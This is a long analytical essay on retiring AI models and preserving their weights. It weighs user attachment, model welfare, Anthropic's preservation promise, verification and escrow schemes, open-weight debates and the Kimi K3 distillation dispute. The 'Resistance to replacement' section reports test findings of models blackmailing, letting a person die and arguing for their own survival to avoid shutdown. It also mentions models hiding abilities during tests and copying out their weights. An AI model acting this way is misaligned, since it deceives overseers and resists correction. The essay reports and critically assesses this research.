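| Avoiding harmful or unqualified advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance, but the differences in recognising a crisis and in leaving professional advice to professionals were not. In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis during the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-4o was better at leaving advice to professionals.

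The empathy result is weak evidence that users lost nothing. The scripts gave every model the same messages and no shared history, whereas many campaigners were mourning a relationship that had lasted months. A scoring guide drawn from clinical psychology also may not measure what campaigners meant by warmth. Keeman and Keeman tested GPT-5-mini rather than the larger GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o for paying users. The difference in recognising a crisis is more worrying for the campaign, because a person in danger is unlikely to notice that a model has failed to recognise the danger if its reply is comforting.

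Campaigners can reply that users remain attached to a model after it is switched off. When an update changed the behaviour of Replika, a companion app, users described loss and betrayal, according to research that Keeman and Keeman cite. A sudden removal may therefore hurt the people it aims to protect. The objection also has little force against someone who used GPT-4o to write advertising copy. This reply makes a good case for a slow withdrawal with plenty of warning and better crisis safeguards in the meantime, but a much weaker one for keeping the model on sale indefinitely.

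Users' reliance on a model is a reason to keep it accessible, but it supports very little else. Storing the weights doesn't help someone who wants to talk to Rui. Publishing them would help some of these users, but no company would be watching for signs of a crisis in someone running the model at home.

### The model's own interests

Another argument for preservation is that some AI systems might have interests that matter morally, and permanently destroying such a system might wrong it. Storage is cheap, so advocates say developers should keep the weights until people understand the question better.

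*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues that there is a "realistic, non-negligible chance" that some AI systems will be moral patients in the near future. A moral patient is a being whose interests matter for its own sake, as a dog's do. The claim is about possible near-future systems, not any particular model that a company has since retired. A model's plea for its life is poor evidence either way, because a language model can produce a moving one whether or not it is conscious.

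In *On model weight preservation*, a response to Anthropic's November 2025 promise to keep its models' weights, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) sets out the case for the policy before explaining why he opposes it. Without trying to settle whether AI can be sentient, he thinks some precaution is warranted, in the spirit of what the researcher Anders Sandberg calls the Principle of Assuming the Most. Developers should therefore take seriously the possibility that retirement harms a model. He finds that this possibility, together with the value of old models for research and for customers, makes a considerable case for keeping the weights.

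Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggest in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022) that developers of the most advanced AI systems permanently store enough information to reconstruct them, so that people could later revive them and give them better lives. Ideally, they say, developers would store the full state of each running copy when it stops, not only the weights that all the copies share.

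It is unclear whether the possible moral patient would be the model or the character that develops in one long conversation. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes people who attribute personhood to a persona made up of a model and its context. If they are right, Anthropic's archive of weights is not enough, and the conversations would have to be preserved too. A host that had both the weights and the full text of a conversation could resume it more or less where it stopped.

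The obvious objection is that a stored file computes nothing, so it can't feel relief at its survival or distress at its confinement. A hosted model also runs only while it is answering a request, so retirement doesn't cut short a life that was continuing between requests. It is hard to see how keeping the weights on a disk could be better for the model than deleting them.

Defenders of storage can base their case on the life a model could have if it were run again, even if the stored file feels nothing. A patient under a general anaesthetic also feels nothing, but it matters a great deal to the patient whether the surgeon lets them die, because of the life they could have afterwards. The comparison is weakened by the fact that surgeons intend to wake their patients, while a company can promise to keep a model without intending ever to run it again. Storage is good for a model only to the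 extent that someone may one day revive it under decent conditions, but it does at least leave that decision to people who may know more.

Some philosophers also question whether interests require experience. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites Ladak's view that an AI system with sufficiently complex preferences and goals may have moral standing with or without consciousness. On this view, deletion could frustrate a model's goals even if the model had never felt anything. But a model in storage makes no progress toward a goal such as helping people, so the file again matters mainly because someone might run it.

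*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* argues that deleting an AI could cause harm whatever the AI can feel, because a family or community might have given it an important role in their lives, and deletion would damage those relationships. This avoids the problem of consciousness, but the argument is no longer about the model's interests and is closer to the one from users' reliance. A family that had lost its AI would want to talk to it again, so it would not be enough for a company to keep the file.

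The welfare argument itself supports keeping a model's weights. It gives little reason to keep the model available for use, unless being used is good for it. It may also count against publishing the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could run thousands of copies, retrain them or treat them cruelly. A person who takes the possibility of model welfare seriously should therefore hesitate before signing a petition for open weights.

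### Resistance to replacement

Anthropic keeps old weights partly for safety. A model that expects its developer to delete it might deceive or sabotage the people trying to replace it, and it would have less reason to resist if it expected to be preserved. By this reasoning, developers should promise to keep the weights and make the promise believable.

The evidence comes mostly from staged tests. Häggström points to Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study that placed leading language models in simulated situations and led them to believe they faced shutdown. Models attempted blackmail, and in one kind of simulation they were willing to let a person die. Anthropic has also reported that Claude Opus 4, in fictional scenarios, argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It preferred ethical means but behaved worse when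 the scenario left it none.

These results fall well short of showing that storing weights makes anyone safer. The researchers wrote the scenarios to see whether bad behaviour could occur, so the results are little evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use. Language models have also learned from many stories in which a computer resists being shut down, and a model given a similar plot may simply continue it in the usual way. The behaviour would then depend on the story rather than on a settled wish to survive. It could still be harmful, since a model acting out a story with access to a real email account could send a real threat.

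The tests also do not show that a promise of storage would change a model's behavior. Researchers would have to run the same scenarios with and without a believable promise and compare the results. There is some reason to doubt that the promise would work. If Claude Opus 4 objected most strongly to a successor with different values, it was apparently responding to what would happen after its withdrawal, which storing its weights would not change. The model must also believe the promise, which reaches it only as text in its training data or instructions, and developers who run such tests already give their models false information about shutdown.

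Häggström rejects the argument for a different reason. He argues that if a company adopts a policy because the alternative might provoke its AI into dangerous behaviour, it should never have built and deployed that AI. He fears a society that organises itself to avoid angering its machines. Supporters of storage can agree that nobody should deploy such a model and still want a cheap precaution in case somebody already has. Keeping a file is a very small concession, and his worry is stronger against larger ones, such as keeping a model in service because it objects to retirement.

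If the argument works at all, it supports keeping models' weights, provided the models know about this and have reason to believe it. It doesn't support publishing the weights, and it supports continued access only if models care about running and not just about survival.

Häggström's main objection to keeping every model is also about safety. People keep discovering what a model can do for months after its release, and a capable model might hide its abilities during tests before release. If a company learned that a model already in service could help someone build biological weapons, it would have to shut the model down quickly. If it kept the weights, someone might steal them, or the model or a related one might copy them out. He concludes that Anthropic shouldn't have made its promise.

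One of his readers suggested a compromise in which the company would move the weights to an offline, high-security facility, let safety researchers study them for a while and set a date for permanent deletion. This would preserve the evidence of what had gone wrong without keeping a dangerous model forever. It would also weaken the promise for the models whose resistance is most dangerous, because they would be the ones deleted.

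## What developers have promised to keep, and how outsiders could check

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its retired models. This promise, which Häggström opposes, is the only known general commitment of its kind by a leading developer. Anthropic has also kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, in use. Outsiders can see whether Opus 3 still responds, but they currently cannot check that the weights of the other retired models exist. Techniques for checking are available, but no developer is known to use them.

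### Anthropic's promise, clause by clause

Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models and of models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward". The part about public models has no starting date, so on a natural reading it reaches back to Claude 1, which the company had retired a year earlier. Anthropic didn't confirm in its post that it still had those weights, or define "significant". A model that it trained, tested and shelved before its staff used it much would probably fall outside the promise. Intermediate versions saved during training probably would too, although researchers would need them to find out when a model acquired some trait.

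Anthropic has promised to keep the weights for, "at minimum", "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". That guarantee would end just when the weights were most at risk. If Anthropic went bankrupt, a liquidator would decide what to do with them, with the aim of raising money for creditors. The post also doesn't cover what would happen if another company bought and absorbed Anthropic.

Anthropic has since restated the promise in its constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and behaviour it wants its models to have. Fortune (2026) reported on a new version in January. By June the constitution contained an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights. Anthropic also said in it that it would try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceased to exist. This goes further than the 2025 post but commits Anthropic only to an attempt.

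The exception for extreme cases weakens Anthropic's promise. It gives a legal duty only as an example, and Anthropic decides what else counts as extreme. A court order would override company policy anyway, so the exception matters mainly for these other cases. One might be a model that turned out to help people build biological weapons, which is the case that worries Häggström.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model when deprecating it. Staff ask the model about its development and use, and what it would prefer for future models, and record all its replies. The company stores the transcripts with the weights, along with its own analysis of how people used the model. It promised to preserve these records but did not commit to publishing them or to acting on the model's preferences.

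Anthropic first tried the interviews with Claude Sonnet 3.6, an informal name for the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's replies were mostly neutral about its retirement, but included requests that Anthropic standardise the interviews and give more help to users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then took two steps that probably cost it little, writing a standard procedure and a support page.

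These interviews are weak evidence of what a model prefers, if it prefers anything. Anthropic concedes that the context and the model's confidence that the interview is genuine can both bias the answers. Outside researchers could test this by interviewing the model themselves with different questions, but only while they still have access to it.

The commitment doesn't require Anthropic to let anyone use a stored model. Anthropic says on its page of retirement dates that it hopes to make past models public again "at some point", but it gives no date. The promise also covers only the weights. Anthropic says that keeping them preserves its ability to bring old models back, but bringing them back also requires software that can load the weights, which the post doesn't mention.

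### The terms for Claude Opus 3

Anthropic gave six months' notice before it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, and the model is still open to paying subscribers and to API users who apply. Anthropic said it would grant API access "liberally" and encouraged anyone who would find the model valuable to ask. It set no end date for access and did not promise to warn users before ending it. The 60-day notice rule covers retirement, which has already happened.

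Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of it, and because it was the company's best-aligned model when it was released, meaning its behaviour came closest to what its developers intended. Anthropic presented the arrangement as an experiment.

Opus 3 also got a newsletter, Claude's Corner. In its retirement interview, the model said it was interested in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users, and staff suggested a blog. Anthropic planned weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review each essay and post it by hand, but they don't edit the text and said they would rarely veto anything. The Decoder wrote in *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* that the line between philosophical caution and marketing was increasingly blurred. The newsletter does little for preservation, since readers can't use it to question the model.

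Anthropic's terms for Opus 3 were still the same in October 2026. The company hasn't extended them to any other model, although it retired seven more between February and November, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5. It plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027.

### Why serving a model costs more than storing it

Anthropic says it can't do the same for every model because the cost of serving them rises roughly in line with their number. If so, each additional old model adds about the same cost, but Anthropic has not published how much that is.

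Anthropic has never disclosed the size of Opus 3, so any cost estimate is rough. If the model has a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, its weights take up two terabytes. Thirty-two of Nvidia's H200 chips would hold them, with room for the working memory each conversation needs. If those chips cost $35 to $120 an hour in total, depending on the discount a large customer can get, keeping one copy loaded all year would cost about $300,000 to $1 million. Storing two terabytes in a commercial cloud costs a few hundred dollars a year.

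By December 2026, Anthropic had retired twenty versions of Claude. If every one were that large, keeping one copy of each loaded would cost about $6 million to $21 million a year. The early models and the small Haiku models presumably need fewer chips, so the hardware cost would probably be lower. That is still a significant sum, but it's small compared with what a leading developer spends on training and running its new models.

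Fees from users would cover some of this cost. At $15 per million tokens of input, an old model would need to process between 2.3 million and 8 million tokens an hour to cover the rent on those chips, which is well within their capacity. But demand for old models is uneven. Suppose a researcher sends 80,000 requests of 4,000 tokens each. At 400,000 tokens a minute, the job takes more than 13 hours and might occupy the whole set of chips. It brings in about $4,800 and costs between $470 and $1,600 in rent, so it makes money. Then no one sends another job for two weeks, until five people each send one just before the same conference deadline. The company has to pay for idle chips in between, and either keep spare ones for the rush or let requests fail. Those chips could have earned more by running a current model that customers use around the clock.

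Keeping old models in service also takes up engineers' time. Developers constantly change the software that serves their models, and each change has to work with every model still in service. A developer could instead freeze a separate copy of the software for the old models, but engineers would still have to fix its security flaws and adapt it whenever the company replaced its chips. This is presumably part of what Anthropic means when it mentions "complexity" as well as cost.

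Much of the expense comes from answering quickly at any hour. A company could instead limit each user to a few requests a minute, put large experiments in a queue, or load each old model on announced days. A historian can wait a few days, but someone who talks to the model every evening would find this a poor substitute. Cheaper access would therefore satisfy researchers better than most of the people who signed the petitions. Cost is a good reason not to keep every model on normal service, but a much weaker reason to shut researchers out. Anthropic's application process for Opus 3 is a step toward limited access, because the company can limit use by choosing whom to admit.

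### What other developers have said

OpenAI's one well-known remark about keeping old weights concerned only GPT-4. When the company withdrew that model from ChatGPT in 2025, Sam Altman posted a farewell promising to "keep your weights on a special hard drive to give to some historians", as LatestLY reported. He named no historians, date or conditions. He went further than Anthropic in one respect, because he spoke of giving the weights to somebody outside the company. But the post is not a policy, and supporters of GPT-4o can't infer anything from it about their own model. OpenAI didn't mention the weights in its notice retiring GPT-4o.

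In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months' notice for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires faster retirement. The developer who complained in October about GPT-4o's shutdown the following January presumably had this rule in mind. OpenAI promises its API customers longer notice than Anthropic's 60 days, but only Anthropic promises to keep the weights afterwards.

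In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, an independent developer called Lify asked OpenAI for a published policy on what happens to a model's weights at retirement, and a minimum record of each major model's behaviour, limitations and contribution to research. Lify also wanted a review period in which researchers and civil society could comment before a retirement. OpenAI could publish the policy without promising to keep any weights, and researchers would at least know which models they were about to lose permanently.

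Google, Meta and xAI have made no known commitment to keep the weights of their retired closed models. All three have published the weights of some other models, so copies of those exist outside their control. The companies may well keep all their old models anyway, because storage costs so little, but they remain free to stop.

### Proof of retention

A company that has promised to keep a model could still delete it, by accident or on purpose, and nobody outside would know. Cryptographers had already developed ways for someone to show they still have a file without handing it over. Proof of retention, proposed in 2026, would apply these methods to the weights of retired models.

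The developer first registers a fingerprint of the weights, made with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that gives the same one. Publishing the string again every year would not prove that the company still has the weights, because it could delete all two terabytes of them and keep the string. To check, someone has to set the company a new challenge each time that it can answer only with the file.

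One established method is to cut the file into small blocks, hash each block, and keep hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. That hash is the fingerprint entered in the public register. A two-terabyte file cut into one-kilobyte blocks has two billion blocks, so the pairing takes 31 rounds.

For each check, a public source of random numbers picks some of the blocks, so the company can't prepare for the choice. The company returns each chosen block with the 31 other hashes needed to compute the fingerprint from it. Anyone can repeat the 31 steps of that computation and see whether the result matches the register.

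The check doesn't have to cover the whole file. If the company has lost a fraction f of the blocks, a check of k random blocks will miss the loss with probability

(1 − f)^k

If 1% of the blocks were lost, a check of 460 random blocks would have a 0.99^460 chance, or just under 1%, of missing the loss. To guard against smaller losses, the developer can add redundant data before registering the file, so that it could rebuild a few missing blocks.

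Each such check exposes less than half a megabyte of the weights. A company that objected even to this could use a zero-knowledge proof, which requires more computation but shows that the company has the data without revealing any of it. Both methods leave the weights where they are, so they create no extra copy that could be stolen.

A correct answer proves that the company could read the registered file on the day of the check. It doesn't prove that the company will still have the file a year later, or that it still has software that can run the model. If the company has deleted the weights, a failed check will reveal the loss but can't restore them. The checks would therefore mainly deter deletion and give early warning of failing disks.

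A more serious gap is that these checks don't establish, at registration, that the file contains the model's weights. A developer could register a two-terabyte file of zeros, keep it unchanged for thirty years and pass every check. To prevent this, an independent auditor would have to load the registered file on the developer's own machines, send it the same prompts as the public service, and compare the replies. The comparison would have to be sensitive enough to detect a quantised copy, which might answer much like the original.

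The best time to do this is while the model is still on sale. For a model that has already been withdrawn, such as Claude 1, an auditor would have to rely on the company's internal records and on old prompts and replies that users happened to save.

Another safeguard would be evidence of how the weights were produced. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, introduces "Proof-of-Training-Data", a procedure for convincing a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights. A file of zeros would fail because no training run produced it. But a company could pass with a real model other than the one it had sold, so the auditor would still need to compare the file with the public service.

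Anthropic has more to gain from such checks than its competitors do. It keeps weights partly because models may resist replacement less if they expect to survive it, and a long public record of passed checks would give models better reason to expect that than a blog post does.

### Escrow, registries and legal deposit

A developer that proves it has kept a model's weights still holds them and decides who may use the model. Johnson and Obradovich (2024), in *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, accept that developers have a reasonable interest in restricting access to outdated models. They call on developers and policymakers to better balance that interest against the value of preserving the technology and letting scientists study successive versions. Escrow, registration and legal deposit already exist for other products, and each would balance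 these interests differently.

Under escrow, a developer gives a copy of the weights to a neutral third party, which may release or use it only in circumstances listed in a contract, such as the developer's bankruptcy. Business customers sometimes demand this for the source code of software they depend on. An escrow agent could also test from time to time that the model still runs, which proof of retention can't show. The archive that Article 11 has offered would be such an agent. To reduce the risk of theft from the second site, the developer could encrypt the copy and divide the key among five organisations, any three of which could together decrypt the copy.

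*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments require developers to register their most advanced models before deployment. The registry would hold information about the models but not their weights. Each entry would include the model's size, the computing power and kinds of data used to train it, its test results and the security measures that protect it. Developers would have to confirm or update their entries twice a year, and could face fines set as a percentage of annual turnover.

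Such a registry would be a convenient place for developers to file a fingerprint of a model's weights and, twice a year, proof that the weights still exist. But McKernon and colleagues want governments to collect only the information needed for oversight, so lawmakers would first have to make preservation one of the registry's purposes. They also set the registration threshold above the models in use in September 2024, which would leave out both Claude Opus 3 and the original GPT-4o.

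Many countries require publishers to give a national library a copy of each work, a rule known as legal deposit. A similar rule for AI would put model weights in a public institution whether or not the developer agreed. The library could keep the weights closed for some years, then let researchers query the model under supervision, much as readers consult rare books on the premises. This would probably require new legislation, because existing deposit rules are meant for published works, and a company that sells access to a hosted model has not published its weights.

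Libraries have experience preserving digital files. A librarian writing in Inside Higher Ed recommends starting with the standard methods, including copies in different places, open file formats and fixity checks, which recompute a file's fingerprint and compare it with the recorded one. But few libraries have had to protect a file that a foreign government might want to steal, and fewer still own the chips to run a very large model.

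The differences matter most when a developer goes bankrupt or changes hands.

| Arrangement | If the developer fails | If another company buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Anthropic's expires, apart from its intention to try to save the weights | The new owner could rewrite it |
| Proof of retention | The checks stop, which raises an alarm but saves nothing | Anyone can see whether the new owner still has the files |
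| Escrow | The agent still has a copy and can act on the contract | The copy is safe if the contract binds the buyer |
| Registry | The entry survives, but the weights may not | An updated entry shows who is now responsible for the model |
| Legal deposit | The library keeps its copy | The library keeps its copy |

Only escrow and legal deposit would reliably preserve the weights through a bankruptcy, and both require the developer to accept a copy outside its control. Escrow is quicker to arrange because it needs no new law, but it must be in place before the company gets into financial trouble, since a liquidator would have little reason to give away an asset that creditors could sell. Anthropic could make its intention to preserve Claude's weights beyond the company's lifetime enforceable by signing an escrow contract.

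## The case for proprietary control

Escrow, legal deposit and publication would all put a copy of the weights outside the developer's control. Developers have four main arguments for refusing: they need to recover training costs, only a host can monitor a model and withdraw it, they may be held responsible for a model they can no longer change, and published weights help rivals and hostile states. These arguments apply mostly to publication, since a company can store old weights without giving up any control.

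### Recovering the cost of training

A developer pays for training before it sells anything, whereas copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. If anyone may run the weights, other hosts can sell the same model without paying to train it, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. The developer then recovers little of its investment, and investors have less reason to fund the next model.

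Suppose training costs $1 billion and the developer earns $6 per million tokens above its running costs. The developer breaks even after selling about 167 trillion tokens. If a rival host sells the same model at $1 above running costs and the developer has to match that price, it needs to sell 1,000 trillion tokens to break even.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced AI. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) answers that investment often survives free substitutes. Companies have built Android and large cloud businesses on Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows does. He also argues that free models do little harm if customers still pay for the best model, and that if customers switch, the best model wasn't worth its price.

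But even if customters pay for the best model until a free one comes close, those few months might not bring in enough to cover the cost of training. The argument therefore gets stronger as open models catch up. Bank of America analysts estimated that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, cost half as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Fortune, 2026).

The argument is much weaker for a retired model, because the developer has already stopped selling it. Publishing the weights could only cost the developer sales of newer models to people who would be content with the old one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had enough paying customers in its last months for this to matter a little, but it almost certainly would not matter for Claude 1.

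### Watching, correcting and withdrawing a model

A developer that hosts its own model can filter requests, close accounts and withdraw the model if it discovers a danger after release. Someone who runs downloaded weights can ignore every correction, so a developer that wants to be able to fix its mistakes has to control the hosting.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which proprietary control was useful but incomplete. A China-based studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 false personas on dating apps, and the personas talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, which it couldn't have done if the studio had run the model on its own machines. But the studio's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the conversations Anthropic sampled.

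In another case from the same document, a researcher planning risky work on a bird-flu virus used Claude Sonnet 4, then moved to Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic deprecated Sonnet 4. Anthropic's filters blocked such work on its stronger models, and the company judged that the older models had given mostly clerical help. But a host that keeps old models in service has to update their filters too, or people will use those models to get around the newer safeguards.

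A host's control can also hinder people defending themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to review more than 17,000 actions. Hosts could let vetted organisations past the filters, as Anthropic does with its cyber models through Project Glasswing, but this helps a victim only if the vetting happened before the attack.

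### Responsibility for a model nobody can recall

People who believe a model has harmed them may sue its developer, as families have sued OpenAI over GPT-4o. A developer that still hosts the model can repair or withdraw it. Once the weights are published, the developer can't repair or withdraw other people's copies, but it could still be sued over them because its name is on the model and it has money to pay damages. Developers can therefore reasonably hesitate to publish weights.

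Critics can reply that responsibility should fall on whoever controls the model. Stout suggests that firms providing access to a model may be the "least-cost avoiders", the parties who can prevent harm at the lowest cost. He is referring to firms that sell API access, but the same reasoning would apply to a company that hosts downloaded weights. Someone who removes a model's safeguards has also made a choice that the developer did not make.

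This works less well for faults that were there from the start. The developer tested the model and may have known about them, while a later host may not. A licence can disclaim responsibility towards the person who accepts it, but not towards a stranger whom the model harms. Legislators could reduce the risk by protecting developers that publish an old model together with its test results and known faults. Without such a law, a developer has more reason not to publish a model it withdrew as unsafe than one it withdrew to save money.

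### Rivals and hostile states

A leading model's weights contain the results of a training run that many competitors and governments don't have the chips to repeat. Publishing the weights gives them those results and lets them adapt the model to purposes its developer would never have allowed. A country that wants to stay ahead would therefore do better to keep its best models closed.

One objection is that a country also gains influence when others build on its models. Masnick (2026) argues in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that if a generation of programmers builds on Chinese models such as Kimi and Qwen, these will become the standard infrastructure for new software. American restrictions on open models would speed this up.

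The argument from rivalry also weakens as a model ages. Chinese companies already publish models near the frontier, so China would gain little from the abilities of GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. It might still learn something from how OpenAI built the model.

Keeping weights closed may also protect owners less than they hope, because rivals can still distil a model from its replies. The US government says the Beijing company Moonshot AI did this to build Kimi K3.

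### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. The company claimed that it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5 (Gordon, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). He said Moonshot had built a platform that switched between routes to American models to avoid detection.

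Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios calling legitimate distillation "vital" to open innovation, and large-scale covert distillation unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

In distillation, a developer sends a prompt x to the stronger model and saves its reply, a series of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. It then trains its own model to make that reply more probable, by adjusting the weights to reduce

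L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the developer's own model gives to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The stronger model's weights appear nowhere in the calculation, so locking them away doesn't prevent it. The owner can only restrict who buys replies, how many they buy and how much each reply reveals. Anthropic, for instance, now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training.

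Distillation is not a substitute for training a large model. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that distillation helps developers refine a model for particular tasks, but the earlier training that builds its basic abilities needs enormous computing power. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Moonshot. At 2,000 tokens each, those exchanges would total 46 billion tokens, while the earlier training typically uses trillions.

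Moonshot denied that K3's gains came from distillation and told a Chinese newspaper that they came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot could have made those changes and also trained on Claude's replies. In a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and applied a double standard, because American companies distil Chinese models too. It also pointed to the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases.

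The timing counts against the specific claim about Fable. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and disabled it three days later on government orders, and that it stayed offline for nearly three weeks. The public could use it for only about two and a half weeks before K3 came out. Several people told Masnick that they didn't see how Moonshot could have distilled it in time. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence.

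Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of replies, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude. But such text also circulates online, and the name alone doesn't show which Claude model wrote it.

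Anthropic has stronger evidence about Moonshot's conduct in general. In February it traced a distillation campaign to the company by matching details attached to the requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In September it reported that Moonshot had secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in ten days, and had presented Claude's replies as Kimi's. Anthropic said Moonshot saved some of these exchanges for training. Moonshot declined to comment, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

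The September findings come from Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders can't inspect. They describe an effort aimed at Opus models and don't mention K3. There is good public evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's replies on a large scale for training, but much weaker evidence that it built K3 from Fable. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's ability came from Claude.

Hosts can make copying harder. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters in November that American safeguards had slowed its development, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, The Business Times reported. If so, one company's defences partly shift the copying to its competitors' models. A model that is no longer in service can't supply new replies, so preserving its weights doesn't create this risk unless people can still use the model.

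Critics also call Anthropic a hypocrite. It paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models (Fortune, 2026). Masnick considers distillation a form of learning, no more theft than training on books. That is a fair challenge to the word "theft", but it doesn't excuse the thousands of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic describes.

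### The July letter and Amodei's reply

K3's release also prompted talk in Washington of restricting Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined that weekend, but Anthropic never signed. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, including Amazon.

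The signers compare open weights to open-source software, which supports most of the internet. They admit that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, because closed models can also fail or be breached, and outsiders may not notice.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military supremacy or repression. He argued that this danger does not depend on whether the government publishes its weights, and that the most dangerous model might be a secret one. His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models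 for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will be badly aligned. Open weights may make this worse, but stopping American businesses from using them would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

| | The letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Banning open weights | Against | Against |
| Access, competition and customer control | Open weights improve all three | Agrees, though on competition only "for some use cases" |
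| Safeguards | More people can find faults and develop protections | The opposite is at least as likely |
| Attack and defence | Defenders need models as capable as attackers' | Attackers may have a lasting advantage in biology |
| Distillation | A normal technique; use targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction | Agrees on targeted measures; wants a crackdown on industrial-scale operations |
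| Requests to government | Computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, no premature restrictions | Tighter controls on chips for China, action against distillation, mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models |

The main disagreement is about what should happen before anyone knows how dangerous a model is. The signers want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants tests before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. His rule covers both open and closed models, but it would probably restrict open ones more. If a closed model failed the tests, its developer might add filters on its servers and release it anyway, but a developer publishing the weights couldn't make anyone use the filters.

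In his headline, Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. This overstates Anthropic's position, because Amodei supports proposals that would exempt less capable models from testing. The letter's comparison with software is also weak, because a programmer can find a faulty line by reading source code, but nobody can find a model's faults just by reading its weights. However, people who have the weights can run tests that a closed host would not allow.

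Neither document discusses withdrawn models. The signers defend the freedom to publish weights but don't ask any company to do so. OpenAI could therefore sign the letter a few days before the opensource4o coalition asked for GPT-4o's weights and still leave that request unanswered.

### Do the positions follow the money?

Several critics said Anthropic was protecting its business. The investor Bill Gurley wrote that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy", and the venture capitalist David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, accused the company of trying to "kneecap open source". The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* adds that when the government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic protested that other models already offered the same capability. The letter's signers could make much the same argument against a ban on Chinese models.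 But the article acknowledges that the cases differ because Anthropic was asking to keep selling a model under its own control, not to give the weights away.

The same suspicion applies to the other side. Nvidia sells more chips, and Dell more servers, when more companies train and run models. The letter's request for more computing power would bring Nvidia customers, while the chip controls Amodei wants would reduce its sales. Microsoft and Amazon can charge for running open models that someone else paid to train, though they also sell access to closed ones. Software companies such as Box and ServiceNow benefit when the models they build on get cheaper. Amodei's requests would equally benefit Anthropic, since chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors and a crackdown on distillation would protect its revenue.

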